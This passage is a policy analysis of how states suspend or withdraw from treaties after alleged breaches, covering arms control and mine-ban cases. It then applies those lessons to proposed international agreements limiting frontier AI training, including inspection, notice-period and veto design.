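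In the late 1990s, the Caribbean states of Guyana, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago denounced human rights agreements after international bodies had interpreted them in a way that effectively abolished the death penalty there. Helfer notes that the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights still kept its jurisdiction over what Trinidad and Tobago had done before its denunciation took effect.

In all these cases, the departing states were under scrutiny, as North Korea was in 1993. A state that accuses another has much less scrutiny to escape, especially under an arms control treaty that provides no court. Reagan's advisers feared that a dispute process would delay an American response for years, but this made them wary of declaring a breach and did not lead them to withdraw. India faced a tribunal in 2025, but it ignored the proceedings and remained a party to the Indus treaty. The wish to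 avoid review therefore convincingly explains why accused states withdraw, but for accusers it mainly explains why they do not seek conciliation.

### The limits of Article 60

Article 60 lets a single party to a multilateral treaty suspend it but not leave it. If the INF Treaty had become multilateral, this is a good legal explanation for why the United States both suspended it and withdrew from it in 2019.

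New START was a bilateral treaty, so either Russia or the United States could have claimed a right to terminate it for breach. Neither did, because Russia wanted something to bargain with and the United States wanted the treaty's limits to survive.

A breach claim may add little when a treaty has a withdrawal clause. Taheran (2023), in *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination*, imagines an American president who calls the allies' low defence spending a "material breach" of the North Atlantic Treaty and announces that the United States will leave. The treaty lets any member leave on a year's notice without giving a reason, so the president would not need the accusation. Article 60 would at most let the United States suspend the treaty, and only if the allies had actually broken it. The accusation would serve to justify the decision politically, much like the pretexts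 that Waldock found in older cases.

### Wanting to leave for other reasons

The governments in the table most likely withdrew because they no longer wanted the treaties, whatever the other parties did. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences. It left the INF Treaty over a Russian violation, but it also wanted missiles to counter China. When Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty in 2023, it had not implemented it for almost sixteen years. Where governments still valued an agreement, they chose measures that kept it in force, as the United States did with the INF Treaty until 2018 and with New START in 2023.

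Helfer's wider survey of exits points the same way. It groups them into four overlapping kinds:

- States leave to challenge a rule or rebuke an institution, as Bolivia and Ecuador did when they left the convention on investment arbitration in 2007 and 2010.
- They leave, or threaten to, in order to gain bargaining power.
- Other states force them out. In the 2000s the European Union demanded that countries seeking membership denounce their investment treaties with the United States, though it later accepted amendments.
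- They replace an old treaty with a newer one on the same subject.

Helfer's four reasons for withdrawal do not include responding to another party's violation. This omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because Helfer treats responses to breach as a separate subject, but the list does show that states have several other reasons to withdraw.

Hungary is an exception, since it wanted to abandon the Danube project but still argued breach. Taheran notes that the 1977 treaty had no withdrawal provisions. The Indus treaty has none either, so India could not give notice and leave. Both governments had to rely on general treaty law, and breach was one of several grounds they tried.

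A government may withdraw to press for change, without wanting to leave for good. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s for this reason, and later rejoined both. This tactic works best against an organization that needs the departing member's money. Withdrawal from a bilateral arms treaty also frees the other side, so a government that wants to bargain may prefer suspension, as Russia did with New START.

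### Who may end a treaty under American law

Recent American presidents have ended treaties on their own. According to Taheran, early presidents usually sought or received approval from Congress first, and the practice of acting alone developed gradually. The first Trump administration left at least twelve major international agreements, including five Senate-approved treaties.

Congress tried to regain some control in the defence act for 2020, which barred the use of funds to suspend or terminate the North Atlantic Treaty or to give notice of leaving it. President Trump responded in a signing statement that such provisions conflicted with the president's exclusive constitutional powers. Taheran argues that these powers are not exclusive and that the Supreme Court could still decide the question, because its dismissal of Senator Goldwater's case in 1979 did not settle it. In *Presidential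 Power to Terminate International Agreements*, Koh proposes a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement would require as much congressional approval as joining it did.

Under the Vienna Convention, other governments can rely on a withdrawal notice signed by the US President or Secretary of State. A withdrawal could therefore be valid under international law while Americans were still disputing whether the President had the power to make it.

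American law gives a president a modest reason to prefer the withdrawal clause. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* describes the conventional view that a president may withdraw without Congress if the withdrawal is valid under international law. A president can meet that condition fairly easily by following the clause, while one who suspends for breach must be right about the breach. But this reason cannot have decided the INF case, because Congress had endorsed suspension and not mentioned withdrawal.

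The rules on returning to a treaty probably affect the choice between withdrawal and suspension more than the rules on leaving. A US administration that wants to bind its successors has reason to withdraw, because they would need the Senate's support to rejoin but could end a suspension without it. Russia's suspension of New START had the advantage of being easy to reverse, because the law allowed the president to do so alone.

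### Speed

Withdrawal is faster than suspension only if the suspending state follows the Vienna Convention's whole procedure, including the search for a settlement after an objection. In practice, states suspend much sooner than that procedure allows. The United States suspended the INF Treaty six months before its withdrawal took effect, and India put the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance the day after the attack in Kashmir.

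Most withdrawal clauses require longer notice than those in arms control treaties. Helfer gives twelve and six months as the most common notice periods. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) reports that a four-month period would be at the 28th percentile of 86 previously studied agreements, so the NPT's three months is fairly short. Even so, a government in a hurry would suspend rather than withdraw. Speed helps explain why states skip the Article 65 procedure, but it doesn't explain well why they withdraw.

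### Evidence from larger samples

Helfer's 2005 article counts 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, using records from the United Nations, the International Labour Organization, the Council of Europe and other bodies. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member through withdrawal, which suggests that a few treaties had turned out badly for many of their members. Adjusted for the growing number of ratifications, the rate of withdrawal stayed roughly level or fell slightly over the period. Helfer concludes that withdrawals are infrequent but a regular part of treaty practice.

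The count shows that states use withdrawal clauses, but it did not cover breach claims, so it cannot show whether states prefer withdrawal. It also leaves out treaties without an exit clause and all bilateral treaties, although Helfer says withdrawals from bilateral treaties are much more numerous. For example, the count would not include the ABM Treaty, which most likely stayed bilateral to the end.

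A state can use a withdrawal clause only if its treaty has one. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) found such clauses in 60 per cent of a random sample of mostly bilateral treaties. According to Helfer, almost all the human rights agreements in the sample had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found them in nearly 90 per cent, so the overall share depends heavily on the sample. The ABM, INF, CFE and New START treaties and the NPT all had a withdrawal clause. If the 2010 sample is a good guide, most security agreements lack one, and a state in such an agreement might have to rely on breach or another general ground.

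Many treaties also lack their own rules on punishing violations. Koremenos (2014) contrasts the NPT, which has none, with the International Coffee Agreements of the 1960s, which set out punishments in detail. Koremenos argues that states may omit such rules deliberately and rely on informal punishment. This would help explain why governments often respond to violations of security treaties with economic sanctions or new weapons programmes, without mentioning Article 60.

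None of these studies counts how often states have used Articles 60 and 65, so the evidence on frequency consists of lawyers' judgements. For example, Hollis thinks states largely ignore Article 65, and Hagiwara found little practice before the Vienna Convention. Both judgements are consistent with the cases in the table.

### Disputes that leave no record

Every dispute in the table became public, most because the parties failed to settle them. If one government privately asks another about a suspicious site and gets a good answer, or sees the problem corrected, neither has much reason to announce it. The treaty commissions also meet in private and disclose little, as the INF commission did in 2016.

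Helfer's count has a similar gap because it excludes withdrawal notices that states revoked before they took effect. It would therefore omit a state that gave notice, won a concession and stayed. Successful threats to declare a material breach are even harder to find, since a state may make them only once, in private.

These missing cases probably make treaty disputes look more destructive than they are. They also make it impossible to say how often a breach claim works. The record of failed claims in court is also incomplete, because a government that expects to lose may settle before judgment. The defeats of India, Hungary and Greece do not show that a well-founded claim would also fail.

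Undetected violations are also missing from the record. Helfer asks why a government would withdraw publicly if it could cheat in secret with little risk of discovery. If the United States had not discovered the 9M729 tests, Russia would appear to have considered leaving the INF Treaty in 2007 and then decided to comply.

### Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Convention

Ukraine's conduct in 2025 shows what a state may do when it cannot withdraw in time. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 prohibits its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal takes effect only after the conflict ends.

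Russia never joined the Mine Ban Convention and has used antipersonnel mines extensively in its war against Ukraine, which is a member. According to Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* (2026), the Ukrainian government published a statement on its decision to withdraw on 30 June 2025. Withdrawal could not have freed Ukraine from its obligations during the war, and three weeks later Ukraine notified the United Nations of a suspension instead. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) quotes the notice, which suspended the Convention as of 17 July "in accordance with the provisions of the Vienna Convention" but named no article.

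Ukraine could not use Article 60 to suspend the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention because Russia was not a party, so its use of mines could not breach the treaty. International law professor Robert Kolb adds in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that the humanitarian exception in Article 60(5) would probably have prevented a suspension even if Russia had been a party.

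Ukraine justified its suspension by claiming a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law* (2025) argues that this article does not apply during armed conflict. Kolb is less certain. Ukraine may have joined the Mine Ban Convention on the assumption that it would not have to fight an enemy free to use anti-personnel mines, and Article 62 excludes only changes that the parties foresaw, not all those they could have foreseen. But the Mine Ban Convention bans the use of these mines "under any circumstances", and a rule about using weapons matters mainly in war. Kolb also notes that no international tribunal has accepted a claim of changed circumstances since the Vienna Convention entered into force. Ukraine's argument is respectable but would probably fail, and even a good argument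 would not have allowed it to suspend without consulting the other parties.

Kolb also considers whether a state that may withdraw from a treaty can take the smaller step of suspending it. He accepts this in principle, which is more permissive than the usual reading of the Vienna Convention, but only if the state meets the conditions for withdrawal. Those conditions would delay Ukraine's suspension until the end of the war. The same reasoning would somewhat support Russia's 2007 suspension of the CFE Treaty, because Russia waited the 150 days that the treaty required for withdrawal.

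Austria, Belgium, Norway and Switzerland formally objected to Ukraine's announcement that it was suspending the Convention, and Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* also lists New Zealand and Colombia. Switzerland condemned Russia's invasion and its use of mines but said that the announcement had no legal effect. In December 2025 the parties' annual meeting affirmed that the Convention does not allow suspension and called on Ukraine to keep engaging "as a State Party". Ukraine did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The parties responded collectively within five months and without a court, while most of the suspensions in the table never received a collective response.

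Five other countries that feared a Russian attack were free to withdraw because they were at peace. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. None suspended the Convention. This suggests that Ukraine used suspension as a substitute for a withdrawal that would have come too late. The comparison is imperfect because a country at peace can wait six months more easily than one under attack.

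In older cases, states behaved similarly when a treaty had no exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and several allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, though neither organization's charter provided for withdrawal. Helfer found that these states returned within a few years, accepted the organizations' description of their absence as a temporary break in participation, and often paid part of the dues they had missed. Their withdrawals therefore became close to suspensions for legal purposes.

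Blocking withdrawal therefore kept these states in the treaty but did not make them comply with it. Helfer warns that overly strict exit rules can lead to widespread violations when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome, and Kolb fears that the wartime rule may discourage states from joining such conventions. By August 2026, Ukraine had still not filed a notice of withdrawal. Mine Action Review described Ukraine's use, production and stockpiling of mines as the most serious violations in the Convention's history, while noting that Russia was using mines on a far greater scale.

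## How an AI treaty could keep violations under review

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. If governments negotiate one, they can settle in advance what happens when a party breaks it. Most of the arms control treaties described so far left this to general law, or to a commission that could act only by agreement. Time would also matter more than it did with missiles, because a state with enough computer chips could break a limit on AI training in three days, whereas Russia took about a decade to develop and deploy the 9M729.

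### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how powerful a system may be, and it does not cover national defence.

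Under Article 35, a party may denounce the convention at any time by notifying the Council of Europe's Secretary General, without giving a reason or claiming that its supreme interests are in danger. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. This easy exit does little harm in a human rights convention, because a state that leaves gains no head start over those that stay. Under a treaty that limits AI training, three months could be long enough to build the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

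Governments discussed AI often in the autumn of 2026 but set no such limit. In September, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions, but neither side explained how, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

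Other governments have gone further, though only in statements. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Its published signatories come from twenty countries and the European Commission, but not from the United States or China. The same month, Singapore's foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention but said it was too late to call for a halt (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). In November, a group of governments and companies pledged to test the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

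A state cannot materially breach a pledge or a dialogue, so the rules on breach and exit exist only in proposals.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that superintelligent AI built too soon would probably cause human extinction. Its draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. This limit is strict enough to rule out the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with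 Annotations*, a related text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters call many of their numbers guesses that need further study.

An Executive Council governs the agreement. At first its only members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus. A technical body tracks chips and monitors training, but either Council member can veto that body's decisions.

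Article XI sets out what happens when one party suspects another:

1. The accuser notifies the accused, the Council and the head of the technical body. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees to one, the accused must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
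3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

The five-day deadline is half the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long.

Article XII allows Protective Actions ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. A state needs credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, and must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. It can act without a finding by the Council, which reviews the action afterwards. The drafters hope that short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling. They base the article on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and only a very broad reading would count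 a training run as one. A new treaty could not widen the right, because the Charter prevails over other agreements.

#### The duties of a state that leaves

Article XV copies the supreme-interests clause and lengthens the notice period to twelve months. During that year, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. They want to make leaving difficult because if one country left to build superintelligence, others could follow.

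The drafters seem to have had a violator in mind, but the withdrawal duties apply equally to a victim. If the United States left because China had cheated, it would have to surrender its data centres under the supervision of a council on which China sat. No government is likely to do that. The United States would probably suspend the treaty for material breach instead, since Articles XI to XV don't address suspension and Article 60 of the Vienna Convention would still be available. The strict exit clause would therefore encourage an injured state to choose suspension, which requires no surrender of chips and no supervision.

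The clause is also hard on smaller parties. The Council can amend the agreement by its own consensus, without the approval of the other members. A country that objected to a new restriction could leave only by giving up most of its AI hardware.

### Finke's shorter notice period

Finke starts from a different worry, that a country outside the treaty might catch up. The proposal assumes that China and NATO members cap the computing power used for training. The cap would last five years, while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw earlier over extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

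Finke derives the four months from the time it takes to build a data centre. In the scenario, an outside country that used to be far behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and has started building a data centre to house them. The parties need to be free of the treaty before that country finishes building. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes twelve months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. Finke notes that construction could become faster, and that the calculation assumes the parties cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth.

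This is a sensible way to choose a notice period for that danger, but it does not help much against a cheating party, which may already have a suitable data centre full of chips. The reasoning also depends on a limit so high that only a very large facility could reach it. A site able to exceed MIRI's much lower limit would be smaller and probably quicker to build.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke bases this on the controversial withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT, and on the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships. But the naval treaty did allow exit. By Finke's own account, after about fourteen years any party could end it on two years' notice without giving a reason, and Japan did. The treaty therefore supports delaying exit for a fixed period better than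 it supports leaving out the withdrawal clause.

Without a withdrawal clause, a state wanting to leave during the five years would have to argue breach or a fundamental change of circumstances, as Hungary and India did unsuccessfully. Finke thinks the second ground might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. But Article 62 excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and negotiators who left out a withdrawal clause because no outsider was close would have foreseen this one.

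### How quickly a data centre could break the limit

Suppose a treaty among many states bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. One government suspects another of carrying out a banned run at a data centre with 10,000 chips. The accused government says the site only runs existing models for customers.

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak rate, the site performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reaches the limit in 250,000 seconds, or slightly less than three days. In 90 days it could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 31 times the limit. The table applies the same rate to the periods in the two proposals and in treaty law.

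| Period | Length | Possible computing, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Acknowledging a complaint, MIRI draft** | 36 hours | 0.5 |
| **Explaining the suspected activity, MIRI draft** | 5 days | 1.7 |
| **American deadline to Russia in the INF dispute** | 60 days | 21 |
| **Normal wait under Article 65** | 3 months | 31 |
| **Notice of withdrawal, Finke** | 4 months | 41 |
| **Notice of withdrawal, MIRI draft** | 12 months | 126 |
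| **Objection to conciliation report under Article 66** | About 28 months | About 290 |

These figures assume that a single run uses the whole site all the time. They measure only computing, which is a rough guide to how dangerous a model would be. But they show that a procedure designed for missiles would finish long after the suspected run had ended.

The violation would also be harder to undo. Russia could have destroyed its missiles and launchers in front of inspectors. A trained model is a set of numbers that its owner can copy and hide, so a government that promised to delete one could not easily prove it had no copies left. Scher and colleagues add that once a sufficiently dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would require more invasive inspections.

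### The suspected violation under each legal route

If the accuser invoked a material breach under Article 60, it would have to wait three months before suspending the treaty, except in cases of "special urgency". It could claim such urgency much more convincingly than the United States could have in 2018, because the run might be over within days. Since the agreement would be a disarmament-type treaty, the accuser could suspend it towards every party without their consent.

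A breach claim gives the accuser no right to enter the data centre, so the accuser would learn nothing new by making one. A valid suspension of the whole treaty would also release the accused from the limit in its relations with the accuser. The accused could then carry on with the run, and each government could send the other's inspectors home.

An accuser could withdraw without proving anything. However, an honest accuser would have to observe the limit for another four or twelve months while the accused might be ignoring it. Inspections should continue meanwhile and could reveal the truth, but an ordinary notice of withdrawal would not require anyone to investigate the suspicion. Once the notice expired, the accuser would lose its access to inspections. The accused would still owe compliance to the remaining parties, but they might have weaker intelligence services.

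Countermeasures would keep both governments bound by the limit. For example, the accuser could stop chip exports that it owed the accused and resume them when the training run stopped. It could not sensibly respond with a large training run of its own, because that would wrong the innocent parties and be hard to reverse. Refusing the other side's inspectors would be reversible, but the halt in New START inspections shows how much knowledge governments can lose that way.

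Under the MIRI draft, an accused country would have to explain itself within five days. If the Council then approved an inspection at once, inspectors could be inside the site by the sixth day. By then, the site could have performed about twice the permitted number of operations since the complaint. The training run would still have broken the treaty, but the country would not have had months to continue it in secret. This procedure works well against a country outside the Council. If the United States or China were accused, however, it could refuse consent, and no inspection would follow its explanation.

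| | Suspension for material breach | Withdrawal | Countermeasures | MIRI draft's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the accuser learns** | Nothing new | Only what routine inspections show before it leaves | Nothing new, unless the pressure works | The accused's explanation, and an inspection report if the Council agrees |
| **Is the accused still under the limit?** | Not towards the accuser | Yes, towards the parties that remain | Yes | Yes |
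| **Is the accuser still under the limit?** | No | Until the notice expires | Yes | Yes |

### Requiring a finding before suspension for breach

Negotiators could forbid any party to suspend the treaty for a violation until a review body had found that one occurred. This rule would deter the pretexts that Waldock described and leave a public record. It would also delay an honest accuser who needed to respond quickly, and the delay could be indefinite if the body never reached a decision.

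A deadline would answer much of this objection. The treaty could give the body fourteen days, for example, and let the accuser suspend if the body had not answered by then. Meanwhile, the suspected site would have to shut down, and inspectors would confirm that its chips were off. Article VII of the MIRI draft similarly requires operators to switch off AI hardware if the technical body cannot get sufficient assurance about its use.

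A false accusation would then deprive the accused of some computing time, but the loss is bearable. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost roughly $310 million. If chips last four years, two idle weeks waste about $3 million of that, plus any lost business. A limit on complaints would prevent a rival from making false accusations every month. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

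The body would also need evidence that an accuser could show to others, the kind of evidence the United States lacked in the INF dispute. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe one method, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors test the register, for instance by rerunning some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too little chip time remains for a banned run. The evidence would come from the site, so the accuser would not have to reveal its intelligence sources.

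The rule has a gap because the withdrawal clause requires no finding. A state that disliked the review could invoke its supreme interests and leave. Negotiators could narrow the gap by making any withdrawal notice that alleges a violation automatically start the same review. The state could still withdraw, but its allegation would be examined.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), as summarized in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, proposes that a pause in AI development begin when AI safety institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable. Technical institutes might also be better placed than diplomats to judge whether a training run had broken a limit, though governments would still have to decide whose institutes to believe.

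### Inspections that continue during suspension and notice

A treaty could require its inspections, chip registers and review body to continue while a party suspends the limits or waits to leave. Courts already apply dispute clauses even when a party claims the treaty has lapsed, and an express provision would protect fact-finding in the same way.

Even a short gap in inspections matters. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), while a site with 10,000 chips provides 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. Inspectors returning after a 90-day absence would have to account for about 97 per cent of that computing time to rule out a single banned run. At a site with 100,000 chips, the share rises to 99.7 per cent. If the operator's records for those months were missing or false, it might be impossible to establish what had happened.

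Inspectors would also need access to more than the suspected site. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several modest data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, carry out one large run together. Very small clusters matter less because, at the rate in the example, the 16 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored would take almost five years to reach the limit.

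The main objection is that a government that has suspended a treaty to race may refuse its rival's inspectors, as Russia did under New START. A rule requiring inspections during a suspension would still help in two ways. An honest government that suspended only to put pressure on the violator could easily show that it was not building anything itself. And a refusal would be a separate, visible breach that could be proved without secret evidence.

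Technology could make refusal less useful. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, and chip licences that could be renewed only if several parties approved. They also suggest placing important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. Their exit clause includes none of these measures. Each would give a foreign power control over computers that a country's companies and hospitals might depend on, and hackers might gain control of them too. Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart examined also need years of development, although inspectors with enough physical access could often do the same job. Finke assumes that the parties have no such switches, and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

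### Allowing only partial suspension

An AI treaty could also specify which provisions a party may suspend. It could allow parties to suspend benefits, such as shared access to computing power and trade in chips, but not inspections or reporting. The other parties could then withhold something a violator wanted without losing any information.

It is less clear whether an injured party should also be able to suspend the training limit. If it cannot, it must keep to the limit while a rival builds stronger models, and it will probably withdraw. One compromise is to let it match the violation. If a review found that the accused had used 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the injured party could train with up to that many. This would be proportionate, but the other parties would then face two countries with stronger models and might demand the same right, so the limit could rise with every violation.

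Restrictions on research are the worst candidates for suspension, because scientists cannot forget what they learn while the rules are suspended. Better algorithms have cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If the research rules lapsed for a year and progress continued at that pace, a training run at the old limit of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that had previously taken 3 × 10²⁴. The parties would have to lower the limit to restore the original protection.

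### Liability after a state leaves

A state remains responsible for violations it committed as a party even after it withdraws, but the North Korean case shows that this responsibility has little practical effect without inspectors or a court. An AI treaty could preserve its review body's authority over a state's earlier conduct for several years after the state leaves. It could also require a departing state to preserve training records and let inspectors copy them before the withdrawal notice period ends.

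Money would be a weak remedy because it is hard to put a price on a dangerous model. A more useful order would require the state to delete the model, open the data centre to inspection or give up the chips used in the violation. A state that had already left the treaty could ignore any of these remedies, as India ignored the arbitrators even while it was still a party to the Indus treaty.

Chip suppliers would have more influence than a tribunal over a state that left an AI treaty. AI chips usually last only a few years, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. A departing state that depended on imports would gradually lose its computing power if the remaining parties stopped selling to it. North Korea, by contrast, could keep using its reactor and its nuclear knowledge for decades. This pressure would work poorly against China, which is developing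 its own chip industry, and against the United States, whose companies design most AI chips.

The MIRI draft relies on threats once a state has withdrawn. The state would be subject to Protective Actions if it appeared to be developing superintelligence. This threat might deter a small country, but it would be either empty or extremely dangerous against a nuclear power. It also would not help establish whether the state had broken the treaty before it left.

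### Long or short notice

A long notice period gives the remaining parties time to investigate and prepare, but it also keeps a state bound by the treaty while its rival is cheating. MIRI's twelve-month period and Finke's four-month period reflect this conflict, since MIRI mainly fears the state that leaves and Finke fears an outsider that the parties cannot stop in time.

An AI treaty could require twelve months' notice for withdrawal, but shorten this to four months or less if the review body found that another party had committed a material breach or that a non-party was about to exceed the treaty's limit. An injured state would then have a reason to take its evidence to the review body, because a finding would let it withdraw sooner, whereas earlier treaties gave accusers little reason to do so.

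The shorter notice period would not help the victim if the accused state could block the finding, because the victim would then face the longest wait. A state might also escape the limit immediately by suspending the treaty for breach while its notice was running, as the United States did with the INF Treaty. The treaty would therefore have to require a prompt finding for suspension too. Otherwise, governments could use suspension to avoid the notice period.

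### A council whose leading members can block findings

The United States and China are the two countries most able to break an AI treaty, and under the MIRI draft either could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic because no agreement would work without both countries, and neither would join one that threatened its security interests. A small council can also act faster than a large one. These are good reasons to give the two countries a leading role, but the INF commission, which also needed both sides' agreement, settled nothing.

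The precedents cited in the MIRI draft support weaker vetoes. The drafters model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the Executive Council votes to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, however, an inspection happens only if every member of the treaty's own Council agrees. The drafters also say that this Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board can decide by vote, as it did over Iran in September 2026.

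Excluding the accused from the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would not work on a council of two, because the accuser would then decide alone. One solution is to add enough members that neither country's allies could control the result. That would make the Council slower, and Washington and Beijing might distrust the new members. Another is to reverse the default, as the Iran deal did with the veto on sanctions. An inspection would begin automatically after an unsatisfactory explanation unless the whole Council, including the accuser, agreed to cancel it. The MIRI draft already has a similar rule for training, which lets either country's inspectors stop a run by withholding approval.

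Either country could abuse automatic inspections to look inside the other's most sensitive data centres. The annual cap, the protection of confidential information and the draft's rule that the inspected country must approve the inspectors would limit the damage. But a government with something to hide could use the approval rule to delay inspectors. A treaty could prevent this by having both countries approve a list of inspectors in advance and letting the technical body choose from it.

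Letting each country veto penalties would do less harm than letting it veto fact-finding. Neither country is likely to accept sanctions or the loss of its chips because a council outvoted it, and trying to impose them could end the treaty. But either might accept inspections and a published technical report if it could still block the penalty. The MIRI draft partly protects fact-finding from a veto by requiring the technical body to give both countries everything it learns, unfiltered. If the body could also publish its conclusions without the Council's consent, the other parties would know whether the accusation was sound before deciding how to respond.
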